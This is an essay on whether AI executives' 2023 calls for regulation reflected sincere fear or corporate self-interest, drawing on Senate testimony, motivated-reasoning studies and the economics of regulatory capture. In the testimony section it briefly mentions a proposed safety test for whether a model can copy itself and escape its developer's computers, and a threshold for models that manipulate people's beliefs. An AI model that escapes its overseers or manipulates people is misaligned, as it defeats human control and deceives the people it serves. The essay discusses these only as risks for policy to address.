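# Sincere concern or strategic interest: AI executives' calls for regulation in 2023

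## What the executives said in 2023 and what is disputed

In 2023 the heads of three leading AI companies (Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind) warned that AI might cause human extinction and asked governments to regulate or oversee the technology. Senator Dick Durbin told a hearing that May that he could not recall large companies coming before the Senate to "plead with us to regulate them" (Hendrix 2023, *Transcript*). Critics answered that the warnings served the executives' own companies, and people still disagree about who was right.

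### The three companies in spring 2023

Altman, a former president of the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, co-founded OpenAI as a non-profit in 2015. By 2023 the non-profit governed a business with outside investors. OpenAI's chatbot, ChatGPT, had set off what Newsio (2023) called a frenzy in the technology world, and other companies were trying to match it. Google had just launched a competitor, Bard, while Microsoft was using OpenAI's technology in its Bing chatbot. In March OpenAI released GPT-4, a large language model (a system that learns from text and produces more of it), which had passed a simulated bar exam in the company's own tests (SiliconANGLE, 2023). OpenAI earned money from ChatGPT subscriptions and from developers who paid to build on its models.

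Google was behind its rivals in chatbots. Hassabis had made his name with AlphaFold, a system that predicts how proteins fold. His larger ambition, according to Time's *DeepMind’s CEO Helped Take AI Mainstream. Now He’s Urging Caution*, was artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a machine that can do the full range of human intellectual work. His unit now also had a commercial job. The Decoder (2023) reported that the new Google DeepMind team was developing Gemini, a model for a wide range of Google's products.

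Anthropic was a younger start-up, which The Jerusalem Post described as backed by Google. Amodei had worked at OpenAI before he co-founded Anthropic as a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated public purpose besides profit. Anthropic called itself a safety and research company, and Axios' *Lawmakers seek cautious AI approach in hearing* (2023) noted that it had taken longer than OpenAI and others to release products. It launched Claude 2, its chatbot for American users, only in July.

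### A pause, and then a licence

In March 2023, before the executives began calling for regulation, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that works on threats to humanity's survival, published an open letter asking AI laboratories to stop training models more advanced than GPT-4 for at least six months. If the laboratories did not stop quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. At an event at MIT in April, Altman said the letter was "missing most technical nuance about where we need the pause". Business Insider also quoted him agreeing with parts of the letter and pointing out that OpenAI had spent more than six months on GPT-4's safety between training and release.

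On 16 May, Altman testified before the Senate Judiciary subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law. In his opening statement, he said only that the government "might consider" a combination of licensing and testing for models above a threshold of capability. He was more definite when Senator John Kennedy asked each witness what rules they would make as king or queen for a day. Altman said he would create an agency to license any development effort above a certain scale of capability, with the power to take the licence away. He would set safety standards in the form of tests that a model must pass before deployment, such as a test of whether it can copy itself and escape from its developer's computers. He would also require audits by experts independent of both the company and the agency.

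Senator Jon Ossoff asked where the threshold would lie. Altman said the easiest way to set it was by the amount of computation that goes into a model, though the number would have to change as algorithms became more efficient. He preferred a threshold based on what a model can do, and offered two examples off the cuff: manipulating a person's behaviour or beliefs, and helping to create new biological agents. He wanted lighter treatment below the threshold for start-ups, independent researchers and open-source developers, who publish their models for others to run and modify. He said the pressure "should be on us, it should be on Google". He also warned against rules that a company like OpenAI could bear but a smaller one could not. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of the field who sat beside him, raised the related danger of regulatory capture, in which regulation is made or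 applied to serve the regulated industry instead of the public.

Altman's proposal left a lot out. When Senator Mazie Hirono asked what a licensing scheme would look like, he said he wanted it for the approach to AGI, which "may take a long time", and not for what models could do at the time. On that account, none of the products OpenAI then sold would have needed a licence. For current systems he supported smaller measures, such as labels on generated images and published test results. He did not ask for a duty to disclose training data, which Marcus pressed for repeatedly. When Senator Marsha Blackburn asked him to promise not to train on artists' work without their consent, he said artists should benefit but did not make the promise. Senator Josh Hawley suggested letting injured people sue AI companies under a new federal right. Altman thought they could probably sue already, and said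 clearer laws would be good.

He also rejected the pause again, telling Hawley that audits, adversarial testing and safety standards mattered, not a "calendar clock pause". He did expect that OpenAI would some day find something it did not understand and have to stop. He added that the company was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months. On that timetable, a six-month pause would not have directly delayed OpenAI's next flagship model.

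Extinction hardly came up at the Senate hearing. The chairman, Richard Blumenthal, read out an old statement by Altman about superhuman machines and the survival of humanity, and suggested that Altman might have had jobs in mind. Altman responded by talking about jobs. Marcus then said that employment was not Altman's worst fear and that Altman had never told the senators what was. When pressed, Altman said his worst fear was that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world".

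Observers formed opposite impressions of Altman. Marcus said for the record that Altman's sincerity about his fears was apparent to someone sitting next to him. According to Understanding AI's *Congress shouldn't rush into regulating AI*, Blumenthal told reporters afterwards that Altman was "night and day compared to other CEOs". Gizmodo's *ChatGPT Creator Wants an AI Regulatory Agency and That’ll Totally Work* (2023) described Altman's appearance as a charm offensive in favour of light-handed law. Altman did not speak for the whole industry, since Christina Montgomery of IBM opposed a new agency and asked Congress to regulate particular uses of AI rather than the technology itself.

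### The post on superintelligence and the extinction statement

Six days later Altman and two colleagues, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever, published OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023). They wrote of existential risk and thought AI systems could conceivably exceed expert skill in most domains within ten years. Their proposals went further than Altman's in the Senate. They suggested that the leading developers might join a single project under major governments, or agree to limit how fast capability at the frontier could grow each year. They also thought that eventually the world would probably need a counterpart to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear facilities, with authority to inspect AI systems, require audits and restrict deployment. The proposed limit on growth is close to what the pause letter's signatories wanted, though *Governance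 of superintelligence* gives no figure or date for it.

They said that models below a "significant capability threshold" should be exempt from licences and audits, and that the risks of existing systems seemed comparable with those of other internet technologies. They also gave two reasons why OpenAI was building powerful AI. They expected the benefits to be enormous, and they thought that stopping everyone from building it would take something like a global surveillance regime, which might still fail. The second reason is a form of the race argument, the claim that powerful AI will be built anyway, so careful people should build it first.

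On 30 May the Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a non-profit in San Francisco, released its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence that begins "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" and places that risk alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The long list of signatories included Altman, Amodei and Hassabis, along with many academics who did not run AI companies. It is the only text from 2023 signed by all three men that uses the word "extinction".

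The sentence deliberately proposes no policy, such as an agency, a licence or a pause. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, told Fortune that longer statements lose their core message and that people object to small details. He hoped the sentence would inspire further thought about policy. In the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023), he called for global action on the scale of the effort against nuclear war, but the executives had not signed the press release. Meyer (2023), in *Sam Altman has signed a new open letter on A.I.'s dangers*, suspected that the lack of detail attracted them because it made the technology sound powerful and ruled out nothing their companies might want to do later.

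### Amodei in July, Hassabis in October

Amodei testified before the same Senate subcommittee on 25 July. In his *Written Testimony of Dario Amodei, Ph.D* (2023), he called the threat to humanity as a whole "at least potentially real", but argued that such a distant risk was hard to legislate about and that Congress might do best to approach it through nearer ones. He focused on biological weapons. Anthropic had spent six months with biosecurity experts studying whether language models could supply the steps in making such a weapon that people cannot find in textbooks or on Google. The models could supply some of these steps, "incompletely and unreliably". Amodei extrapolated that there was a substantial risk they would supply all of them in two or three years.

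His requests were more concrete than Altman's in some respects. He asked Congress to secure the supply chain, from chip-making machinery to the trained models on companies' servers, and to require companies, including his own, to meet strict cybersecurity standards. He wanted every new model to have to pass safety tests, with checks both during training and before release. He also asked for money for the science of testing, which he said was in its infancy, and proposed that an existing body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), oversee the process. He did not ask for a licensing agency or a pause. But he warned the senators that rigorous standards might bring "a substantial slowdown in AI development, and that this may be a necessary outcome", though he hoped they would instead push companies to innovate in safety. He justified building AI by citing its benefits, the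 danger of leaving it to adversaries, and his view that safety research needs access to the most powerful models.

Hassabis asked for the fewest legally binding rules. In late October, shortly before a British government summit on AI safety, he told the Guardian that the world must act immediately on dangers that included help with making bioweapons, and that it should treat the risks of AI as seriously as the climate crisis (Milmo, 2023, *Treat risks of AI as seriously as climate crisis*). He wanted to begin with something like the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, which assesses research and writes reports. Next, as quoted by OODA Loop, would come "an equivalent of a Cern for AI safety", an international research centre modelled on the European physics laboratory, and then "maybe" one day an IAEA-like body that audits. Only that last body would check what companies do, and he proposed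 no date for it and no power to refuse permission. He also told the paper that he was not in the "pessimistic" camp, according to Milmo (2023, *Hope or horror?*), who noted that he had signed the CAIS sentence.

### Two readings

On the concern reading, an executive asked for regulation mainly because he believed AI could cause a catastrophe. The requests fit this belief, since someone who fears systems far more capable than GPT-4 would want strict rules to start at a capability threshold and would see little point in licensing a chatbot that drafts emails. The rules would also have applied to the executives who proposed them. Altman agreed that an agency should be able to put a company like his out of business, and Amodei volunteered that the tests he proposed might slow the whole field. Telling the public that AI could kill everyone is also an odd way to sell it, because it invites people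 to ask why the law lets companies build it. An executive could hold this belief and keep building AI without contradiction if he thought someone less careful would otherwise get there first.

The strategic reading is that Altman asked for regulation mainly because it would benefit his company or himself. This reading rests largely on what his proposals left out. The strictest controls were for the future, and his licensing scheme did not cover products already on sale. When others proposed measures that would have taken effect sooner, such as a pause or a requirement for artists' consent, he declined or avoided a direct answer. A new agency would have needed expertise that the leading companies already employed, so they could expect to help write the licensing rules that later rivals would have to meet. The warnings also advertised the product's power and won executives a hearing among legislators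 without committing them to anything, since none of the 2023 statements was binding. Altman's message changed when the politics did. Fortune (2025) called his Senate testimony of May 2025 "worlds away" from his request for a licensing agency two years before.

Both accounts say "mainly", which leaves room for mixed motives, and the answer may differ from one man to the next.

### When evidence counts

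A fact can fit both readings, so showing that it fits one is not enough to support that reading. Evidence favours a reading only if it is more probable on that reading than on the other. The likelihood ratio measures how strongly the evidence favours one reading, and is the probability of the evidence on that reading divided by its probability on the other.

A waiter may be giving his honest opinion or pushing whatever earns the restaurant most. If he praises an expensive fish that is in fact good, and 90 in 100 honest waiters and 90 in 100 pushy ones would do the same, the likelihood ratio is one. The diner has learned nothing about the waiter's honesty, however warm the praise. If he then says that the soup is better and costs half as much, and 30 in 100 honest waiters but only 3 in 100 pushy ones would say that, the ratio is ten. A diner who began at even odds should now think it ten to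 one that the waiter is honest.

Signing the CAIS sentence is mostly uninformative about motive, because a frightened executive would sign it and so would one who wanted to look responsible without giving anything up. Altman's refusal of the pause is slightly better evidence. Nearly every self-interested executive would refuse, while a frightened one might go either way, depending on how far he believed the race argument. If half of the frightened ones would refuse, the refusal shifts the odds towards the strategic reading by a factor of about two. Amodei's remark about a slowdown is evidence of sincerity, since a lobbyist had little reason to volunteer it. But it probably shifts the odds only modestly too, because it was one hedged sentence in a long document and no bill before him would have held him to it.

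## Belief, sincerity and motive are separate questions

When Gary Marcus told the senators that Altman's sincerity about his fears was apparent, he was vouching that the fears were real. Marcus was sitting next to Altman, but he could not see from there whether those fears were why Altman asked for a licensing agency, or whether Altman preferred a licence to other rules because it would make AI safer. People use "sincere" in all three senses, so two people can agree that Altman was frightened and still disagree about whether he was sincere.

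### Four questions

The word runs together four questions about an executive who asks for regulation:

1. Did he believe that the risk was real?
2. Did he say what he believed?
3. Did the belief cause him to ask for regulation?
4. Did he choose this form of regulation because he thought it would make AI safer?

These are questions about his belief, his honesty, his motive and his choice of rule, and the answers can differ.

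Belief comes in degrees, which complicates judgments of honesty. An executive who puts the chance of catastrophe at 2 per cent can honestly sign a sentence that makes the risk a global priority, since even that chance of extinction would justify great effort to prevent it. He would be dishonest if he told a senator that catastrophe was likely. He can also mislead by saying too little. Altman told the Senate that his worst fear was "significant harm to the world", and six days later he put his name to a post about existential risk. If he already held that view at the hearing, his answer was true but less frank than it could have been.

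An executive can sincerely believe in a risk and still pick the rule that suits him. Suppose he is convinced that future models could help terrorists make a virus, and goes to the legislature for that reason. Two rules would reduce the danger about equally: a licence for future models, or a liability law that lets victims sue over the models he already sells. He asks for the licence because it will cost him less. He believes in the risk, speaks honestly and acts from concern, but he chose between the two rules out of self-interest. Proof that Altman was frightened would therefore not explain why his proposal spared the products OpenAI was already selling.

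An executive can propose a good rule without believing the reason he gives for it. Suppose he privately thinks that talk of AI causing human extinction is fantasy, but his company has an excellent testing department and its rivals have none. He tells a committee that AI could kill everyone and that every new model should have to pass safety tests. He has lied to the committee for money, but the tests may still catch a dangerous model. Whether his motive should count against the tests is a separate question.

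A person can also hold a belief for years without acting on it. An executive who has long feared AI might say nothing until his lawyers tell him that a law is coming and that he should help write it. He then tells legislators the truth about his fears, but he is speaking to them because of his lawyers' advice.

### Motive as what he would have done otherwise

A motive is a cause of action, so one way to test for a motive is to ask whether the person would have acted without it. For an executive who asked for regulation, the two tests are whether he would have asked if he had not believed in the risk, and whether he would have asked if neither he nor his company stood to gain.

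Asking for regulation takes an executive's time, attracts scrutiny and may lead to a harsher law than he wanted. In an invented example, these drawbacks weigh 10, and he asks for regulation whenever his concern and expected gain together weigh at least 10.

| Would he have asked without the belief? | Would he have asked without the gain? | What moved him | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | Yes | Concern | Concern 15, gain 3 |
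| Yes | No | Interest | Concern 3, gain 15 |
| No | No | Mixed motive: he needed both | Concern 7, gain 7 |
| Yes | Yes | Mixed motive, overdetermined: either was enough | Concern 15, gain 15 |

The top row is the pure concern reading and the row below it is the strategic reading. A mixed motive does not automatically refute either of them. A man with a concern of 9 and a gain of 2 needed both to reach 10, but it would still be fair to say that he asked mainly out of concern. With weights of 15 and 15, neither motive is the main one. His critics could prove that the money alone would have led him to ask, and his defenders could prove the same about safety.

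The answer also depends on how much an executive gives up by making the request. If that amount drops from 10 to 2, all four men in the table would ask on either ground alone, including the one whose concern is only 3. If it rises to 20, only the man with 15 and 15 still asks, and he now needs both motives. So the same executive can have an overdetermined motive for signing a one-sentence statement, which takes very little sacrifice, but not for supporting a law that would delay his next product. Overdetermination is most likely when the request requires the least sacrifice, and most of what the three executives did in 2023 required little.

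An executive might pass both tests for a reason unrelated to belief or gain. Senator Kennedy asked every witness what rules they would make, and a witness with no fears and nothing to gain would probably still have named a few out of politeness. The tests therefore need a third case, in which the belief and the gain are both absent. If the executive would have asked for rules even then, neither was his motive. The imagined change should also be small. Without a belief in the risks of AI, Amodei might never have co-founded a company that described itself as a safety company, and then no senator would have invited him, so the comparison should be with a man who has the same job on the same day and lacks only the belief.

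### When interest shapes the belief

The table treats belief and gain as things that one can take away separately. This fails if the gain helped to produce the belief.

Psychologists use the term "motivated reasoning" for forming an honest belief partly because it is convenient to hold. Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, reviewed the experiments and proposed that people who want to reach a conclusion try to build a case for it that would persuade a neutral observer. They search their memory for facts and rules that support it, find enough of them, and do not notice that a different wish would have turned up different facts. But people believe what they want "only to the extent that reason permits", so they give up the conclusion if the evidence against it is strong enough.

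One of her own studies shows the effect fairly cleanly. Men and women read an article claiming that caffeine was risky for women. Women who consumed a lot of caffeine found it less convincing than women who consumed little, but only when the article described the health risks as serious. Men showed no such difference. They presumably held the same opinions about caffeine beforehand, so the women who consumed a lot differed in having something to lose if the article was true.

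Careful study does not remove the bias. In a later experiment that Kunda describes, people who felt threatened by a study of caffeine and disease could tell its stronger methods from its weaker ones, but still rated all of them lower than other readers did. An executive can therefore read widely about AI risk and weigh the evidence intelligently, and his conclusions may still be biased towards his interests.

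Bargaining experiments come closer to an executive's position because they give people a side and something to win. In *Creating Convergence* (1997), Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff paired 98 business students to negotiate a lawsuit in which a plaintiff claimed $100,000 after a collision between a motorcycle and a car. The researchers assigned the roles at random and gave both sides the same 27 pages of evidence. Before negotiating, each student guessed what a real judge had awarded based on that evidence. The researchers rewarded guesses close to the true figure, $30,560, so nobody had a reason to exaggerate.

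Plaintiffs guessed $21,783 more than defendants on average, although both had read the same file. About a third of the pairs failed to settle within half an hour, even though each side paid $5,000 in imaginary legal fees for every five minutes of delay. In other pairs, each side first had to write down the weaknesses of its own case. Their guesses differed by only $4,676, and 96 per cent of these pairs settled.

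Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, reviewed this work and traced the bias to selective evaluation of information. An earlier version of the lawsuit experiment, which Autor (2006) describes in *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias*, supports this explanation. Some participants learned their role before reading the file, and others only after reading it and making their guesses. Participants who knew their role from the start settled less often, as one would expect if the role affects how people read the file.

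The size of the effect is uncertain. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the experiment on role and reading and found a substantially smaller change in the same direction. Their statistical analysis gave most of the credibility to the hypothesis of no effect. They still counted the replication as a success, partly because the lower settlement rate was explained entirely by how participants weighed the legal arguments. Kaplan and Ruffle, in *The Self-serving Bias and Beliefs about Rationality*, objected that most earlier experiments had confused the bias with strategic behaviour. They designed a test of people's beliefs about others' rationality that separated the two, and found very limited support for the bias. It would therefore be rash to assume that an executive's stake in his company greatly distorted his judgement. But the bias could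 be larger in a founder, who has far more at stake than a student in a half-hour exercise and has years in which to build his case.

Where the bias does occur, people appear to believe their own biased judgements. *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (2010) reported that people affiliated with one side of a dispute gave biased judgements even when they had clear incentives to be objective, and that their private judgements matched their public ones. *Self-Serving Bias and Self-Deception* cites college students who inflated their entrance-exam scores although they knew the researchers would check them against the registrar's records. The students may have begun by boasting and come to remember the boast as fact, in which case they sincerely held a false belief.

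von Hippel and Trivers (2011), in *The evolution and psychology of self-deception*, proposed a reason why people might be built this way. They argued that self-deception evolved because it helps people deceive others: someone who believes his own story does not give off the signs of conscious lying, and he is spared the mental effort of keeping two stories straight. This is a hypothesis about the distant past and hard to test directly. If it is right, Marcus's impression of Altman is good evidence that Altman was not consciously lying and poor evidence about where his beliefs came from, because self-deception produces the same manner as a well-founded fear.

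Neither reading fits an executive who sincerely believes in AI risk, but came to believe in it partly because the belief made his work important and his company necessary. The concern reading is right that he asked for regulation because he was afraid, but it wrongly treats his fear as independent of his interests. Those interests did play a part, as the strategic reading holds, but he did not ask for regulation in order to profit from it. The test of imagining that he had nothing to gain therefore has two answers, depending on whether he would still hold the belief. If he kept it, he would still ask for regulation. If he had never had the interest, he might never have formed the belief, and then he would not have asked.

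Motivated reasoning is more likely to have affected an AI executive's choice of rule than his belief in the risk. The women in the caffeine study doubted a risk that threatened them, and by analogy the people who make AI should be inclined to doubt that it is dangerous. The three executives said that it was dangerous, so their belief is a less obvious product of self-interest than it may appear, although a danger that makes their companies look powerful may be somewhat welcome. It was more plainly convenient for an executive to believe that a pause would achieve little, that current products needed only light rules, or that the safest course was for his own company to stay at the frontier (the race argument).

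Knowing about the bias seems to help very little. Babcock and colleagues report earlier work in which telling negotiators about it changed neither their guesses nor their rate of settlement. The negotiators expected the bias in the other side but thought themselves immune. So Altman's warning against rules that only a company like OpenAI could bear does not show that his own proposals were free of bias. Listing the weaknesses of their own case did help negotiators, and an executive who had set out the best arguments against his preferred rule would have given more reason to trust his judgement.

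### Lying, bullshit, hypocrisy and weakness of will

Accusations against the executives often slide from one of these faults to another.

A person lies when they say something they believe is false and intend the listener to believe it. An executive who thinks AI is harmless but tells a senator that it could kill everyone is therefore lying, even if the warning turns out to be true.

In his essay *On Bullshit*, the philosopher Harry Frankfurt defines bullshit as speech by someone who does not care whether what he says is true. A liar, by contrast, has to keep track of the truth in order to steer people away from it. An executive who has never seriously considered whether AI could cause a catastrophe, and who talks about one because senators listen when he does, is bullshitting in this sense. Whether he "really believed it" has no clear answer, because he never formed an opinion.

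Critics who call the executives hypocrites usually mean that they don't live up to the standards they preach, which is different from insincerity, or saying what one doesn't believe. A father who smokes and punishes his son for smoking is a hypocrite, but he may sincerely believe that smoking is harmful. An executive who calls AI dangerous and keeps building it invites the same charge, though he has an answer if he accepts the race argument. It is also not hypocritical to ask for a rule that one does not yet follow. Someone can want higher taxes for everybody without voluntarily paying more, because one person's extra payment would not fund a hospital. This excuse is weaker where acting alone would do some good. A company that wants independent audits to be compulsory could hire an auditor now, and the audit would be useful even if no rival followed.

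Weakness of will is acting against one's own judgement of what is best. For example, an executive might decide that a model needs three more months of testing, then learn that a competitor is about to launch and release his model the day before. He really believed in the risk, but his desire to launch first was stronger. He has not lied to anyone, and if a colleague asked, he might admit that he had done wrong.

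The same conduct can have different explanations. Suppose an executive asks for regulation in public and his lobbyists then work to weaken a bill. He may have lied about wanting regulation, or he may have wanted it and backed down when he saw what the bill would require. He may also have thought the bill was bad, in which case he did nothing wrong. We can't tell which from the lobbying record alone. We would also need to know what he objected to and whether he proposed something stricter instead.

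### A tobacco executive and a surgeon

Two simpler cases show whether the definitions work. In the first, the head of a cigarette company tells a committee that smoking causes cancer and asks it to ban cigarette advertising. His claim about cancer is true, and he believes it. But a ban would help his company, because its brand is already famous and new competitors could no longer advertise theirs. He would have asked for the ban even if he had thought cigarettes harmless. Without the gain he would probably have kept quiet, since he has known about cancer for thirty years and never asked before. By the table's definitions, he acted from interest, although every statement he made was honest. Rules of this sort often also have supporters who want them on moral grounds, an alliance that the economist Bruce Yandle named "bootleggers and Baptists". The existence of real moral reasons for a rule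 does not show that they motivated an executive who backs it.

Suppose a surgeon recommends an operation for which she will earn a fee. She would give the same advice on a fixed salary, and she would never operate on someone she did not expect to help. She acts from concern, and given what she believes, the fee does not affect her advice. Her patient still has some reason to be careful, because surgeons tend to think well of surgery. Years of earning her living from operations may have made her too confident in them, or she may have become a surgeon because she already thought highly of surgery.

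The same difficulty arises in research on motivated reasoning. Kunda cites an early finding that smokers were less persuaded than non-smokers by the Surgeon General's report on smoking, but she points out that they may already have thought smoking fairly safe, so their doubts need not have come from a wish to keep smoking. Babcock and colleagues avoided this problem by assigning the roles at random. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis were not randomly assigned to their jobs. People who think AI will be immensely powerful are more likely to found AI companies, and running such a company gives them reasons to think so. It therefore matters a good deal whether each man held his belief before he had a company to protect.

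## How regulation can benefit the companies that ask for it

Since the 1970s, economists have studied how a company can benefit from a rule that also restricts it, as a cigarette company with a famous brand does from a ban on advertising. In 2023, critics applied this research to the AI executives who called for regulation. The research is less useful for explaining why a particular executive asked for such a rule.

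### Why an industry would want a regulator

The economist George Stigler argued in *The theory of economic regulation* (1971) that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and works mainly for its benefit. He was disputing the view that governments regulate industries mainly to protect the public. He acknowledged exceptions, such as heavy taxes on whiskey, but thought they were rare.

A government can force people to do things, and Stigler argued that an industry can use that power to obtain money, keep out new competitors, weaken substitutes for its products or fix prices. A subsidy attracts new firms, which then share it, so he expected any industry with enough political power to try to control who could enter it. He explained the American quotas on imported oil this way. The quotas cost consumers at least $5 billion a year, and refiners would have been as happy with $2.5 billion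 in cash if they had not had to share it with new refiners.

A licence controls entry well because working without one is an offence. Stigler pointed out that the Civil Aeronautics Board, which decided who could run an American airline, had not allowed a single new trunk carrier since its creation in 1938. The number of licensed interstate truckers fell from about 26,000 in 1941 to about 16,000 in 1959, although trucks carried far more freight and new firms kept applying. Voters put up with such rules because each voter loses too little to make learning about them worthwhile. The companies have much more at stake and can offer a political party votes and campaign money.

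His statistical evidence did not fully support his thesis. The strongest evidence came from the weight limits that American states set on trucks in the early 1930s. As his theory predicts, states allowed heavier trucks where farmers owned many of them and where trucks were less of a competitive threat to railways. But when he tried to predict how early each state licensed barbers, dentists and other occupations, more than half of his estimates were not statistically significant. A retrospective in ProMarket put overclaiming first among the article's weaknesses.

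The economist Sam Peltzman defends a milder version, summarised in Conversable Economist's *Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022). American law requires companies to prove that new drugs are safe and effective. This may well improve health on balance, but it also favours large drug companies, which can afford the trials more easily than small ones. If AI licences worked like drug approval, Altman's critics and defenders could both be right about the effects of licensing.

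Stigler also described limits on what an industry gets from a regulator, and some of them apply to OpenAI. Small firms have more influence in politics than in the market, so they tend to receive a larger share of the benefits. The smallest oil refineries received import quotas equal to 11.4 per cent of their daily consumption, while the largest received 3.8 per cent. Regulation also lets powerful outsiders influence an industry's decisions. A company that asks for an agency therefore cannot be sure whom the agency will favour.

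### Raising rivals' costs

Stigler mostly treated an industry as a single group with a common interest. Critics of the 2023 proposals argue more narrowly that the leading AI companies would gain at the expense of smaller ones. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) supplied the theory for this argument.

A large company that cuts its prices to drive out a competitor loses money at once and profits only later, if the competitor leaves. Raising the competitor's costs can be profitable immediately, because the competitor produces less and the large company can charge more, even if nobody goes out of business. Salop and Scheffman give the example of compulsory product standards, which may shut out rivals while costing the large company almost nothing.

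In their model one large company sets the price, and many small ones sell as much as they profitably can at that price. The large company supplies the rest of the demand:

x = D(p) − S(p, a)

Here x is the large company's output, D is total demand at price p, and S is what the small companies supply when a rule of strictness a raises their costs. The large company gains if, at its original output, the price it can charge rises by more than its own average cost.

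The equation also gives the size of the price rise. If the rule adds ΔMC to the small companies' cost of producing one more unit, and the large company keeps its output constant, the price rises by

Δp = ΔMC ÷ (1 + ε ÷ [(1 − σ) × η])

where σ is the large company's share of the market, ε is the percentage by which buyers cut their purchases when the price rises by 1 per cent, and η is the percentage by which small companies expand supply when it does. Suppose that the large company has half the market, ε is 1 and η is 2. The price then rises by half of the small companies' extra cost. If a rule adds 10 cents to their cost of answering a query, the price goes up by 5 cents, and the large company profits as long as its own average cost rises by less than 5 cents. If buyers can easily do without the product and ε is 4, the price rises by only 2 cents.

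A safety rule could also increase demand, for instance if hospitals bought only licensed AI systems. Salop and Scheffman allow for this and note that customers may then be better off even at a higher price.

### An invented example

Many of the costs of a licence are the same whatever a company's size. These fixed costs work differently from an extra cost per query. Hviid and Olczak point out in *Raising rivals' fixed costs* that the traditional theory concentrated on costs that vary with output. A fixed annual charge gives a small company that stays in business no reason to raise its prices, so the large company gains only if the charge drives competitors out or discourages new ones.

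As an invented example, suppose a law requires every AI developer to run a testing programme that costs $20 million a year. That would be 2 per cent of revenue for a company with revenue of $1 billion and 67 per cent for one with $30 million. Both companies keep 60 cents of each extra dollar of sales after paying to serve the customer.

The small company will probably close unless investors cover its losses in the hope of growth. But even if the large company wins all of the small company's customers, it earns an extra $18 million and pays $20 million for the programme. A rule can therefore burden a small company far more than a large one and still leave the large one worse off.

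The large company gains if 60 per cent of the revenue it wins or keeps is more than its own costs of $20 million a year, which requires revenue above $33.3 million a year. Each 1 per cent that it can add to its prices without losing customers also brings in another $10 million, so a rise of more than 2 per cent would be enough by itself.

Now suppose the law exempts every model below a capability threshold. The small company pays nothing and stays in business, so the large company spends $20 million without gaining any of its customers. The exemption removes the large company's reason to want the law, unless the small company plans to build a model above the threshold.

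Suppose the smaller company was planning a model above the threshold that would bring in another $60 million a year. It would have $36 million left after paying to serve the new customers, and building the model would cost $25 million a year, so without the law it would go ahead and earn an extra $11 million a year. With the testing programme it would lose $9 million a year, so it would drop the plan. The effect on the large company depends on where the new customers would have come from.

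| Who must pay | What the small companies do | Revenue the large company wins or keeps | Change in its profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | One closes and all its customers switch to the large company | $30 million | −$2 million |
| Everyone | Three close and half their customers switch | $45 million | +$7 million |
| Developers above the threshold | They stay small and exempt | None | −$20 million |
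| Developers above the threshold | One drops its plan, which would have taken $60 million from the large company | $60 million | +$16 million |
| Developers above the threshold | One drops its plan, which would have taken $30 million from the large company | $30 million | −$2 million |

A threshold therefore moves the burden from small companies to companies trying to become large. Altman's exemption for start-ups and open-source developers addresses the accusation that he wanted to crush them while they were small, but not the accusation that he wanted to stop them from catching up. Still, a fixed cost would rarely stop a serious challenger, because a developer willing to spend $500 million training a model would be unlikely to give up over another $20 million.

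A licensing requirement could keep out a competitor, because the agency can reject an applicant however much it is willing to pay, as the Civil Aeronautics Board did with airlines. The agency could also reject OpenAI, as Altman accepted, so its value to the company would have depended heavily on who ran it and who wrote its tests.

### What bootleggers and Baptists do for each other

The economist Bruce Yandle, who named the alliance of bootleggers and Baptists, got the idea while working in government. He reviewed proposed federal rules in the 1970s and expected companies to welcome his efforts to get rid of expensive ones, but some were afraid he would succeed. In *Bootleggers and Baptists* (1983), Yandle explained this using the example of laws that closed American bars and liquor shops on Sundays. Baptists supported the laws because they thought drinking was wrong. Bootleggers, who sold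 alcohol illegally, liked having a day without legal competition.

In a second article, *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999), Yandle wrote that the Baptists provide a moral case, which lets a politician support the law in public. They also check that officials enforce it, so the bootleggers don't have to. The bootleggers "grease the political machinery" with part of the money they expect to make. Yandle thought neither the moral case nor the money would normally be enough alone.

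The two sides want different details in a law. Bootleggers want the shops closed on Sundays, but they would not support a ban on Sunday drinking, because they would lose their customers. Yandle's favourite example was a 1977 amendment to the Clean Air Act, which required all new coal-fired power stations to install expensive scrubbers to clean their smoke, even if they burned clean coal. Most environmental groups celebrated, and so did the producers of dirty coal in the eastern states, because clean western coal had lost much of its advantage.

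Yandle later developed the theory with the present-day economist Adam Smith. Their book *Bootleggers & Baptists* broadened the terms to include Baptists who aren't religious and bootleggers who break no law. According to the John Locke Foundation's *Bootleggers, Baptists, and the Growth of Social Regulation* (2015), Yandle and Smith distinguish four forms of the alliance. Bootleggers may borrow the Baptists' language, pursue the same law separately, or support Baptist groups, or the government may bring the two sides together.

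### The theory applied to AI

Marc Andreessen, co-founder of the venture-capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, applied the "bootleggers and Baptists" theory to AI in a June 2023 essay on the firm's website. He called the Baptists naive ideologues and the bootleggers cynical operators, and said that the bootleggers win. After the 2008 financial crisis, he argued, reformers wanted to deal with banks that were "too big to fail", but the big banks co-opted the resulting law, the Dodd-Frank Act, and grew much larger. He thought the same was happening with AI, and would happen even if the Baptists were honest and right about the danger.

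Andreessen did not think they were right. He accepted that attacking people's motives was not enough, and spent much of the essay arguing that AI would not kill anyone because it is not alive and has no goals. That argument is independent of his argument about who profits.

In July, Marc Andreessen said on a podcast that "big companies" wanted a "government-protected cartel" that would shut out start-ups and open-source developers. Confino (2023), in *VC billionaire Marc Andreessen rips the 'big companies'*, asked which companies he meant, but Andreessen's firm declined to give examples. Andreessen had his own interests as an investor in AI companies and a member of Meta's board.

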